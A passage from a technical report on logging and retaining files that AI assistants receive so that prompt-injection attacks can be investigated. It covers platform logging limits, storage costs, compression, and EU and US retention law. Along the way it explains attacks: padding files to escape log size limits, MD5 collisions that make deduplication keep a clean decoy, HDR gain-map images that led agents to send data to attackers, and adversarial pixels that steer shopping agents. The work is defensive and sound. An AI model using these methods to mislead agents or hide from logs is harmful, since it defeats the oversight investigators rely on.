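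The customer also chooses a sampling rate. At 1, Google logs every request, and at 0.1 it logs 10% of them. A sample is enough to measure costs or the quality of answers, but investigations need a rate of 1, because at 0.1 there is a 90% chance that the one request with the malicious invoice is missing. If an attack involves two requests, such as one in which the assistant saves a note and one in which it acts on the note, the chance of having both at that rate is 1%, assuming that Google samples each request independently.

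Even at that rate, Google doesn't record a request and answer that together exceed 10 MB. A request with forty invoices like the invented one would contain about 16 MB of encoded files, so the log would have no entry for it. An uncompressed mono recording with 48,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample would reach the limit after about 78 seconds.

An attacker could exploit a log's size limit, because the sender of a file controls its size. Padding a PDF to 8 MB with an unused picture or other filler would bring the encoded version to about 10.7 MB and keep the whole request out of the log, provided the application and the model accept a file that large. Bedrock's limit is less of a problem when S3 is set up, because Bedrock then moves a large request to S3 instead of leaving it out. On Google's platform, the operator can save large files separately before sending them, or reject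 them.

For Gemini models, the model version field often contains only "default", so an investigator may not be able to tell which version read the file. The logged time is roughly when the answer came back, which could be well after the request if the model was slow.

For Claude models, the logging works only on regional endpoints, so it does not record requests sent to Google's global endpoint or to endpoints that cover several regions.

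For certain advanced models, Google can also share requests and answers with the model's developer in real time. Some developers require this so that their safety staff can watch for abuse, and Google names Anthropic as an example. This sharing doesn't depend on the customer's own BigQuery logging, so Anthropic may have received a copy of a request that the customer never saved. But the sharing is meant for detecting abuse, and the customer may not be able to recover a file this way.

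### Google's multimodal collection

Google has a second feature, designed for files. Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* (August 2026) describes how agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit, and one type of agent from the LangGraph library, can save audio, documents, images and video. The feature uses OpenTelemetry's upload hook to write the content to Cloud Storage, Google's file-storage service, and creates a log entry with references to the stored inputs, outputs and system prompt.

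This is the third of OpenTelemetry's usage patterns, but Google uses its own names for the references, such as gen_ai.input.messages_ref for the reference to the input. An investigator can follow that reference to recover an inline file and connect it to the trace in which the model received it.

To set this up, the operator has to create the storage, give the application permission to write to it, and adjust several settings. Google also specifies a version of a file-handling library, because some versions don't support the feature. Since a failed upload doesn't stop the application, an update to that library could end file collection without anyone noticing.

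Google keeps log entries for 30 days by default and recommends giving the stored files the same retention period. In the invented case, the entry from 6 March would expire on 5 April. If the real supplier asked about its missing payment later that month, the PDF might still be in storage, but the entry connecting it to the employee's request would be gone. Extending the retention period for only the files or only the log would still leave investigators without one of the two.

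Google's viewer can display media from public links after the user confirms, but an investigator who opens such a link could alert the attacker to the investigation.

Google's sample database query calculates a hash of each inline file, which helps find copies. But it calculates the hash when someone runs the query, so the hash can't show whether anyone replaced the file before then. The query also uses MD5, an old hash function for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash, so it can't replace a SHA-256 hash recorded when the file arrives.

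### Tracing tools that expect text

A logging tool may fail to parse a file's details even when they are sent in a standard format. In *LangSmith OTEL*, a question on the LangChain forum, jackHedaya describes trying to send LangSmith, LangChain's tracing tool, a message containing the text "What is in this picture?" and a link to a photograph. The reply explained that LangSmith's OpenTelemetry integration treated such a message as a plain string and did not recognise its separate parts.

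The record therefore still contained the link, but as part of a longer text. A person reading that message could find the link and open it, but a search for all requests with images might miss it because LangSmith had not marked it as an image. jackHedaya later had success sending the raw response body from OpenAI or Anthropic in a different field, so the limitation was in how the integration read certain fields.

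Sentry, a tool for tracking software errors, uses the same field name as OpenTelemetry for messages sent to a model, but it allows fewer kinds of content. Sentry's *GEN_AI__INPUT__MESSAGES* describes a user's message as either a string or a list of text parts, with no part for an image or audio recording. Messages from tools can contain any kind of object, so a screenshot returned by a browser tool might fit, even though one from a user wouldn't.

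### How the defaults compare

To find out what its logging tool keeps, a company can send a test PDF with a known word on a scanned second page, then ask an employee to recover the file from the log alone. The recovered file should have the same cryptographic hash as the original. Repeating the test with a large file, a linked file and an audio recording would show whether the tool treats them differently.

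The table gives the date of the documentation for each tool. "Inline" files are those that the application included in the request.

| Tool | On by default? | File types | Where the file goes | Size limit | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans, April 2026 | No | Any inline file | The trace | Depends on the monitoring product | Depends on the monitoring product |
| OpenTelemetry upload hook for Python, June 2026 | No | Any inline file | Storage that the operator chooses | By default, drops new uploads when 20 are queued | The operator decides |
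| Bedrock with S3, AWS, September 2026 | No | Images, documents and video; audio has a switch in the API | S3 | Over 100 KB, stored separately from the log entry | The customer decides |
| Bedrock with CloudWatch only, AWS, September 2026 | No | None reliably | Nowhere, unless the customer adds an S3 location | 100 KB | The customer decides |
| Request logging, Google Cloud, July 2026 | No | Any inline file | BigQuery | Over 10 MB for request and answer together, not recorded | The customer decides |
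| Multimodal collection, Google Cloud, August 2026 | No | Inline audio, documents, images and video | Cloud Storage | Same upload queue as the Python hook | 30 days by default for log entries; the customer decides for files |

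## How much storage does this take, and what can be discarded?

Files take up far more space than text, which is one reason logging tools leave them out by default. Suppose a system receives 200,000 requests a day, each with 4 KB of text and one 1.5 MB file. The files add 300 GB a day, so keeping them for 180 days takes 54 TB, which is 375 times the 144 GB needed for the text.

As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates that come to about $0.020 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) per month for Standard storage and $0.0012 for Archive storage, which is for rarely read data. *Google Cloud Storage Pricing 2026*, a guide by nOps, which sells cloud-cost software, gives the same figures for US regions. At these rates, the text costs less than $3 a month in Standard storage. The table shows the charges for the files.

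| Charge for the files | Standard | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 54 TB, per month | $1,006 | $60 |
| Deleting files before the minimum storage period, per month | None | $62 |
| Writing 6 million new files, per month | $30 | $300 |
| Monthly total | $1,036 | $422 |
| Reading every stored file once | $14 | $4,315 |

Archive storage is about 17 times cheaper per gibibyte, but other fees remove much of the advantage. Google Cloud charges ten times as much to write a file to Archive, and bills each file for at least 365 days even if the operator deletes it after 180. It would also cost more than $4,000 to read all 36 million files in search of copies of a malicious scan, though an investigator with good log entries may need only a few.

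Small records can cost more in archive storage than in standard storage. According to AWS's price list, *Amazon S3*, two of the service's archive classes add 40 KB of billed metadata to every object, 8 KB of it at the Standard rate. For a 4 KB text record, those 8 KB alone cost twice as much as keeping the record in Standard storage. An operator can avoid most of this added cost by combining thousands of records into one object, but then has to rewrite the whole object to delete a single record.

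### Recordings and screenshots

Speech recorded at 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample takes up about 115 MB an hour. A call centre with 1,000 hours of calls a day would add 115 GB a day and hold about 21 TB after 180 days. A stereo original at 48,000 samples per second takes up six times as much.

An agent that takes a screenshot every five seconds produces 720 an hour. Assuming each is a 0.5 MB PNG, that comes to 360 MB an hour. A hundred such agents working eight hours a day would add 288 GB a day, nearly as much as the 200,000 files in the main example. The figure depends heavily on the pages the agents visit, because a plain form compresses much better than a page full of photographs.

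### Storing identical files once

Many files arrive repeatedly, such as the logo in every email from one supplier. Deduplication software can calculate the cryptographic hash of each new file and, if it already holds a file with that hash, save only a log entry that points to the existing copy. If exact copies made up a fifth of the 54 TB in the example, this would reduce the total to about 43 TB. Deduplication destroys no evidence as long as every arrival has its own log entry and the operator keeps the shared copy until the last of those entries expires. It helps less with screenshots, because two that differ only in the clock or a blinking cursor have different hashes.

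Openlayer's *Trace multimodal data*, the documentation for another logging tool, describes deduplication by MD5 checksum, but two different files can be made to have the same MD5 checksum. MD5 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and carries a 128-bit intermediate result from each block to the next. Researchers can construct two different sequences of blocks that lead to the same intermediate result. If the files are identical after those blocks, their checksums match. The identical part can contain both a clean page and a malicious one, and the few differing bytes determine which page appears.

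An attacker could send the clean version first. When the malicious version arrived, the software would find a matching MD5 hash and discard the new file. The log would then point to the clean invoice, and an investigator who opened it would find nothing wrong. The attacker would have to construct both files, because nobody has published a practical way to match the MD5 hash of someone else's document. Openlayer removes duplicates only within a single trace, so both versions would also have to be in the same trace, for example among forty invoices in one request. An operator can prevent the attack by using SHA-256 or by comparing files byte by byte before discarding one.

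### Thumbnails and converted copies

A thumbnail might take up 15 KB, a hundredth of the original file, which would reduce 54 TB to 540 GB. An investigator can use it to recognise a document but can rarely read the text. On an A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch, 10-point type is about 21 pixels high. In a thumbnail 200 pixels wide, it is about three pixels high, so an account number would be illegible. A thumbnail is also usually a different size from the image the model received, and resizing can hide or reveal text, so the thumbnail may lack an instruction that the model received or show words that weren't visible to it.

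Converting every picture to an ordinary JPEG can remove a second picture from the file. Many phones save high dynamic range (HDR) photographs as a base image with a gain map, an extra layer with a brightness adjustment for each pixel. Screens that support HDR apply the map, while simpler software ignores it and uses the base image. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, calculated gain maps that turn one picture into a completely different one. At full strength, the displayed brightness of a pixel in each colour is

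H = (B + 1/64) × 2^g − 1/64

where B is the brightness in the base image, from 0 to 1, and g is the value in the gain map. To make a white base pixel appear black, g has to be log₂(1/65), or about −6, and to make a black one appear white it has to be about +6.

Five agents each received 120 tasks, such as sending an email or scheduling an event using details in a picture. The agents generally worked from the base image, which contained the attacker's details, while an HDR screen would show the user the intended ones. The attack succeeded in 95% of cases against one agent and in every case against the other four. In one example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sent a budget to the attacker's address.

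If the log contains only a converted copy without the gain map, an investigator finds the attacker's address in the picture and may conclude that the user chose it. The original file contains both versions of the picture. Shen and colleagues built a program that compares them. It flagged all 600 attack images and only one of 134 ordinary HDR photographs, but it can't work on a copy without the gain map. The original file's size can also be a clue. In two cases from a separate test, an unusually large file led Claude Code to inspect the gain map and find the hidden picture.

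Keeping page images instead of a PDF removes the text layer and can change the result of a replay, in which an investigator runs the recorded input through the system again. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), one type of injected command succeeded about 37 percentage points less often on a Qwen model when the document arrived as an image instead of text. The gap shrank to about three points when the attacker could try eight commands, though GPT-5-nano remained less vulnerable to commands in images. An attack that worked through the PDF's text could therefore fail when replayed from page images.

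### What lossy compression removes

Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine patterns most heavily. Attacks that use tiny pixel changes often depend on those fine patterns.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, measured the effect on such an attack. They altered a product's photograph so that a shopping agent would choose that product from a page of five, changing pixel values by about 8 steps out of 255. The changes increased the weight that the model gave to the part of the screen showing the photograph, which contained no hidden instruction. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's product.

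| Model | Unaltered photograph | Altered photograph | Altered, then JPEG at quality 90 | Altered, then JPEG at quality 75 | Altered to survive JPEG, then JPEG at quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 26.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 24.8% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 28.3% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 32.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

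JPEG compression at quality 90, which most people would consider good, removed most of the attack's effect. This is useful for defence, but *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) notes that it works only if the attacker hasn't accounted for JPEG in the attack.

The same result means that an investigator's compressed copy may no longer contain a working attack. With Qwen3-VL, a handful of replays would distinguish the altered photograph from an unaltered one before compression. After compression at quality 90, the rates are 26.3% for the altered photograph and 19.5% for the unaltered one. By a standard statistical calculation, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 600 replays of each, so an investigator who tried ten would probably conclude that the photograph was harmless.

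Some attacks survive compression better than others. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) tested images designed to make models produce harmful text. On the model LLaVA-1.5, an older type of attack image raised the rate of toxic replies from 12.9% to 35.5%, and JPEG compression at quality 90 lowered it to 14.2%. On InstructBLIP, with a different set of prompts, the same type raised the rate of harmful replies from 56.3% to 73.7%, and compression lowered it to 66.7%. The paper's own type raised the rate to 84.8%, and compression lowered it to 71.2%. Both types therefore kept between half and 60% of their added effect on InstructBLIP, although the paper presents its own as much more robust. An operator can't assume that compression either preserves or removes an attack.

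*ADAGIO* (2018) found that compressing speech as MP3 or AMR, a format for phone calls, largely removed adversarial changes that the attacker had not designed to survive compression. In *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020), MP3 reduced the transcription errors that adversarial changes caused in four speech recognisers, but error rates stayed higher than for unaltered recordings. MP3 also worsened the transcription of recordings with ordinary noise, so a compressed copy could lose traces of an attack and introduce new errors. This evidence is older than the evidence on images, and neither paper tested today's models that work directly on audio.

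Lossless compression avoids these problems because software can restore every bit of the original file. It often halves the size of an uncompressed recording, but saves little on JPEGs, MP3s and most PDFs, which are already compressed.

### Hashes alone, and samples

SHA-256 hashes of all 36 million files would take up about 1.2 GB and cost roughly two cents a month to store. The operator can use a hash to recognise a file but not to recover it, so discarding the file is reasonable only when someone else keeps a reliable copy. A public repository that preserves the exact commit might be reliable enough, but the sender of an invoice isn't, because the sender may be the attacker.

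Sampling reduces storage in proportion, so keeping 10% of the files would take 5.4 TB. If the attacker sends the same file k times and the operator keeps each file with probability p, the chance of having at least one copy is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the operator keeps files from a random 10% of requests, it has a 65% chance of keeping at least one copy of a file sent ten times, but a targeted fraud may need just one invoice. Even if the operator has a copy from a wider campaign, it may come from a request in which the model ignored the attacker's instruction, and each victim may have received a different account number.

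Choosing files by risk is better than choosing them at random. The operator could keep every file that was in the model's input when the model moved money, sent a message or changed a record. Saving a note to memory has to count too, since the note can lead to a payment two weeks later.

### Keeping everything briefly

An operator can also keep every file for a short time and extend the retention period only for those that a filter or a person flags. In the example, seven days of files take up 2.1 TB. If 1% are flagged, keeping those for the rest of the 180 days adds about 0.5 TB. The total is around 5% of the space needed to keep every file for all 180 days.

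The start of the retention period can matter as much as its length. In the invented invoice case, the PDF arrived at 08:14 on 3 March and the assistant read it at 10:42 on 6 March. If the operator deleted logged files 72 hours after arrival, it would delete this one about two and a half hours before the assistant read it. The period should therefore restart each time a model reads the file.

With that change, a seven-day period would end on 13 March. The real supplier may not notice a missing payment until the invoice is overdue, which would be 2 April at the earliest if the supplier allows 30 days from receipt. The flag would not help either, because the only filter in the invented record examined page 1 and found nothing. Flagging is least reliable for the attacks an investigator most needs to study, because a hidden instruction that gets past the filters is also unlikely to trigger a flag.

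The share of attacks for which the file survives is

f + (1 − f) × q

where f is the share that the operator flags at the time, and q is the share of the remaining attacks that someone notices before the short period ends. If filters flag 60% and people notice 20% of the rest within seven days, both invented figures, the operator keeps the file in 68% of attacks and loses it in 32%. A company can estimate q from its own records, for instance by checking how long suppliers have taken to report missing payments.

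### A tiered scheme

The scheme below combines risk with time. It assumes that 20% of the requests in the example give the model access to tools that can cause harm, and that the operator flags 1% of the files in the remaining requests.

| What the operator keeps | For how long | Storage in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Text, log entries and SHA-256 hashes for every request | 180 days | 0.15 TB |
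| Original files that reach a model able to pay, send messages, change records or save memories | 180 days after the last reading | 10.8 TB |
| All other original files | 30 days after the last reading | 7.2 TB |
| Flagged files from the 30-day group | Until the investigation ends, here 180 days in total | 0.36 TB |

The total is about 18.5 TB, or $345 a month in Standard storage, compared with $1,006 for keeping every file for 180 days. These figures exclude processed inputs, for which the operator needs either extra space or a hash and a tested recipe for recreating them. The operator could reduce the cost further by moving older originals to Archive. At Google Cloud's prices, though, moving a file with 150 days left saves money only if the file is larger than about 0.6 MB, so the hypothetical 300 KB invoice would be cheaper to keep in Standard.

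At this volume, the tiered scheme saves about $660 a month, which could easily be less than it costs to maintain. Unless the law requires earlier deletion, keeping every original file for 180 days is simpler and loses less evidence. Tiers are easier to justify at a hundred times the volume, where they save about $66,000 a month.

The scheme works only if the software can check which tools the model has when it reads a file. If an assistant that only answers questions is later allowed to make payments, the operator has to move any files still in its conversations or memory to the longer tier. The operator also has to accept losing the file if a harmful answer that involved no tool call goes unnoticed for 30 days. The 180 days are also an assumption. If the invented supplier allowed 90 days for payment and took another four months to complain, the operator would already have deleted the PDF.

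## How long must the files be kept, and when must they be deleted?

The tiered scheme's 180 days is close to the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for keeping logs. But that minimum applies only to certain systems, and the Act rarely requires anyone to log the files themselves. Most operators can therefore decide whether to keep files, but when a file contains information about people, data-protection law limits how long they can keep it.

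Other laws may cover the same file for unrelated reasons. Tax law in many countries requires companies to keep invoices for several years, so in the invented invoice case the accounts department might still have the PDF after the assistant's log has expired. That copy would help an investigator if the department archived the original file rather than a printout or a new scan.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

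Under *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of high-risk systems: stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems built into products that the EU already regulates. Software that screens job applications belongs to the first group. An assistant that reads invoices and pays suppliers probably belongs to neither, in which case the invented company has no logging duty under the Act.

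The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

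This is the only logging rule in the Act that requires a record of input data, and it covers only data that led to a match. If an attacker altered a picture so that the system failed to recognise a wanted person, the rule would not require the operator to keep that picture. Article 26 also mentions input data, but it makes organisations that use a high-risk system responsible for ensuring that the data they control is relevant and representative.

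A regulator could argue that some systems need to log the files themselves to meet the three general purposes. If a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, a log with only the time and the applicant's score may not show that the screening software is at risk from such files. This argument is reasonable, but an operator could reply that the Act names input data only where it must be logged.

The Act requires both the provider, which here means the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Article 19, also reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides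 otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

Article 26 also requires some data to be deleted. Police who use remote biometric identification on recordings to search for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or another authority, within 48 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. That could include the matched images that Article 12 requires the system to log.

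None of these logging duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley says the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### Two unfinished logging standards

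The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standard EN 18229-1, which builds on it, are meant to turn Article 12 into instructions for engineers. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026". This suggests that the international edition is finished or nearly finished, but the page still lists the European version as a final draft.

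The draft standard *prEN 18229-1*, from the European standards body CEN, is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies that write these standards, adopted a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. They would then deal with any comments in the next version. After publication, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

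The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen, so a payment without the usual approval could count. Its examples include changes in sensor readings, accuracy and security status. The arrival of a PDF might count as a change in input from a connected system, but a log can record the arrival without storing the file. In the draft's table of contents, "Input data" has its own heading only under remote biometric identification.

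The draft also requires that, if the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the log be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better rule for investigators than a fixed number of days, because fraud can take months to discover. But the draft defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and it counts damage to property only when that can lead to one of the two, so a diverted supplier payment might not qualify.

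The international draft covers attacks more fully. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists events that should trigger a log entry, including unusual inputs, potential attacks and user requests. A hidden instruction that no filter detects would not trigger the first two, though the employee's request would still produce an entry. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what such entries contain: error codes, severity, recovery steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The list does not include the files the system received. Going by that summary, an operator could follow the standard and still be unable to show an investigator the invoice.

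### Duties to delete under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identifiable person. A supplier's invoice often contains such data, since it may name a contact or a self-employed trader. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation). It sets no fixed retention period, but allows an organisation to keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation).

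An operator therefore needs a purpose and evidence for the period it chooses. Security can be a legitimate interest under the GDPR, and "investigating attacks on the payment assistant" is specific enough to test. If the company's records show that suppliers usually report missing payments within five months, it has a good argument for keeping files for 180 days, but a weaker one for keeping them for five years in case they turn out to be useful. The AI Act's six-month minimum supports keeping the logs of high-risk systems, which is a legal obligation, but gives less support for keeping files the Act doesn't require anyone to log.

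People can also ask an organisation to erase their data under Article 17. The organisation normally has a month to respond, so it must be able to find every file containing that person. It can refuse if it needs the data for a legal obligation or a legal claim. A dispute over a stolen payment would fit the legal claim exception, but the possibility of a future dispute would be a poor reason to refuse every request. A victim may instead want the data kept, and Article 18 lets someone who needs the data for their own legal claim ask the organisation to keep it after the organisation has stopped needing it.

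### When a face or voice becomes biometric data

An ordinary photograph of a face is personal data under the GDPR, but usually not biometric data. It becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that allows the person to be uniquely identified, for instance by turning measurements of the face into a template. Similarly, a voice recording becomes biometric data when software turns it into a voiceprint. The GDPR generally forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

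The AI Act's definition of biometric data, which CEN's European draft repeats, omits the GDPR's condition about unique identification. Data from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics can therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR, so an operator has to check each definition separately.

Searching the logs can create biometric data that they didn't contain before. This happens when an investigator runs face recognition over stored screenshots to find a suspect or compares voices across calls, and when an operator uses face recognition to find every picture of a person who has asked for erasure. Software that only detects faces in order to blur them doesn't have to identify anyone and carries less legal risk.

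The best-known biometric law in the United States, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. A private company needs written consent before collecting them, and must destroy them when the original purpose is fulfilled or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A valid warrant or subpoena can override that schedule. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Act excludes photographs, but courts have allowed lawsuits over face geometry that software extracted from photographs, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one. The Act probably doesn't cover an operator that stores plain images, but it could if the operator adds face search to its log.

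### Why files are hard to redact

Software can redact much of a text log by searching for patterns, such as sixteen-digit card numbers, and replacing them. In an image, it first has to find the information, which may appear several times in different forms. A passport page contains a portrait, a signature, and a printed name and number. Two machine-readable lines of 44 characters at the bottom repeat the name, number and date of birth. Blacking out only the printed name leaves the name readable in those lines.

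Files also contain information about people who have nothing to do with the request. A screenshot of an inbox shows other senders' names, a photograph of a damaged parcel may show a neighbour, and a voice message can pick up a conversation across the room. Those people may not know that an AI system received their data, so they are unlikely to ask for its deletion. Phone photographs often include the coordinates of where they were taken. Removing the coordinates is easy, but the cleaned copy no longer matches the hash recorded when the file arrived.

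Redaction can fail without any visible sign. In a PDF, a black rectangle drawn over a name may leave the name in the text layer underneath, where anyone can copy it. Redaction can also remove evidence. If software mutes background voices to protect bystanders, it may mute the voice that read out the attacker's account number. If an attacker has spread small pixel changes across a picture, blurring a face removes some of them, and replaying the file may no longer reproduce the attack.

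### Files that are illegal to possess

A few uploads are illegal to hold at all, most importantly child sexual abuse material. A logging system can copy such a file into an evidence store, a backup and a folder of thumbnails before anyone sees it. Wanting to investigate an attack doesn't give a company a general right to keep those copies.

US federal law requires online service providers that learn of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Since 2024 they have had to preserve the reported material for a year, up from 90 days. A company that only uses an invoice assistant may not count as such a provider, so it can't assume that these rules protect it. Other countries have their own rules. The operator should decide in advance how to block further copying, restrict access, keep staff from opening or forwarding the file, and get instructions from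 the police or a lawyer about what to preserve and what to destroy. The ordinary log can keep the time, the account, the cryptographic hash and the report number, none of which reproduces the image.

### What zero data retention leaves

Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reason to want a zero-data-retention agreement with a model's provider, because it leaves less data for thieves, courts and the provider's own staff to find. The provider may still have billing records with times, model names and token counts, and sometimes the results of its safety filters. The agreement generally doesn't cover features that depend on stored files, such as uploading a document once and referring to it later.

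In its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI also reserved the right to keep images that its filters flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with such an agreement.

Under the agreement, an investigator mainly loses whatever existed only on the provider's servers, such as the page images in the hypothetical invoice case. A customer that wants both privacy from the provider and a usable record has to make and save those images itself. The sensitive files are then in the customer's storage, and the customer is responsible for protecting and deleting them.

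### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also stop a company from deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their work, and argued that OpenAI lost this evidence whenever it deleted conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

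The order affected ChatGPT's free, individual paid and Team plans, as well as API customers, except those with zero data retention. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and it told users that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. It asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order, but he upheld it in June. Some users tried to join the case to oppose the order, which one of them called a mass surveillance programme, but Judge Wang denied their requests.

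The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end the arrangement, and Judge Wang approved this in October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations had ended on 26 September, except those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The company still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

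The publishers had a serious point, since nobody can search a deleted conversation for copied text. But the burden fell on a very large number of people who had no part in the dispute. The order would also have done little to help someone investigate a hidden instruction, because it referred to outputs and didn't mention uploaded files, and OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data. The order's exemption for zero data retention was practical, since there was nothing to preserve, and it shows why some customers regard not storing data as the only dependable protection.

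### Complete records or minimal ones

Investigators who want complete records argue that nobody can tell in advance which file will matter. The introduction to the international draft standard supports this argument, stating that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Hidden instructions make it even harder to tell which files will matter, because the files containing the most successful ones look ordinary when they arrive.

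Privacy advocates and many engineers prefer not to capture content without a definite need. If a system receives 73 million files a year and its operator needs 500 of them for investigations, the other 99.999% only create risk. A thief can steal them, an employee can browse them, and a court can order their release for a purpose nobody foresaw. OpenTelemetry leaves content out of its default record for similar reasons.

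The disagreement is partly about who bears the risk. If an agent can pay money, the person whose details appear on an invoice may also be the victim of the fraud, and a record protects them. For such agents, the investigators have the better case, provided that the operator limits access and deletes the files on time. But if a chatbot discusses people's medical letters and can't take any action, a leaked archive could easily do more harm than an attack it would help explain, so it is reasonable to store nothing or to keep the files for only a few days.

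### Testing the compromises

Separate access rights are the easiest compromise. Engineers can see times, errors and token counts, while only a small group can open the files. Each time, they must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the system logs the access. This protects the files well against curious employees and fairly well against stolen passwords. It doesn't reduce the amount of data held, so it doesn't satisfy the storage-limitation rule or reassure someone who fears a court order.

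Erasure is more practical if the software encrypts each file with its own random key and keeps the keys in a separate store. Deleting a file's 32-byte key makes every encrypted copy of that file unreadable, including those in backups and append-only storage. Without deletable keys, append-only storage creates a conflict with the GDPR. In the strictest mode of Amazon's S3 Object Lock, for example, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a file before its retention period ends, even if a data-protection authority orders it.

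The keys for the 36 million files in the storage example take up about 1.2 GB. An attacker who deleted them would make 54 TB of evidence unreadable, so the key store needs stronger protection than the files do. A short delay before deletion becomes final also helps, and Amazon's key-management service imposes a delay of 7 to 30 days on its main keys. But a backup of the key store can restore a key that the operator believed it had deleted, and deleting a key does not affect decrypted copies on an investigator's laptop. With deduplication, one stored file may serve several log entries, so deleting its key removes the file from all of them. Regulators may also want assurance that the encryption will stay secure, since the encrypted file still exists.

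A legal hold suspends deletion of particular records when a dispute or investigation begins. In US federal courts, a party that should have expected a lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence can face penalties. A hold can come too late, and its scope is hard to set. In the invented case, if the real supplier complains on 20 April, the company can still save its own copy of the PDF under a 180-day retention period, but a provider that deletes inputs after 30 days would have removed its copy by 5 April. Saving only this PDF could lose the attacker's earlier test messages, while suspending all deletion would repeat the problem with the OpenAI order on a smaller scale. A sensible first hold covers the session, everything from the same sender, other changes to that supplier's details and any file with a matching hash. The company can narrow the hold once it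 knows more.

Redacted copies work for routine tasks such as measuring errors or training staff, but they can't replace the original file because redaction can remove the attack along with the personal data. The combination most likely to satisfy both sides is an encrypted original kept for the full retention period, a redacted copy for daily use, and a hold that preserves the original's key when something goes wrong.

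### Erasing the file and keeping its hash

An operator can erase a file without breaking the hash chain if the chain contains the file's hash but not the file itself. The operator should then add an entry recording when the file was erased, why, and who approved it. Without it, an investigator couldn't tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

Whether the remaining hash is personal data depends on who holds it and what else they have. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it, because some recipients may have no reasonable means of identifying the people. An organisation that can still link the codes to people has to treat the data as personal. An operator whose log connects a hash to a named sender therefore has to treat the hash as personal data, even after deleting the file.

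A plain hash also lets an outsider test guesses at a missing account number. For an eight-digit number in an uncompressed 300 KB invoice, trying every possibility takes a little over eight hours at 1 GB a second. A modified hash can prevent this:

c = SHA-256(r, file)

Here r is a random 32-byte value that the operator stores with the file and deletes with it. Without r, testing a guess at the file's contents is infeasible, because r has 2^256 possible values. But the operator then can't recognise the file if another victim later produces a copy. A keyed hash, which mixes one secret company key into every calculation, is a compromise between the two.

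| What stays in the log | Can an outsider test a guess? | Can the operator recognise a later copy after erasure? |
|---|---|---|
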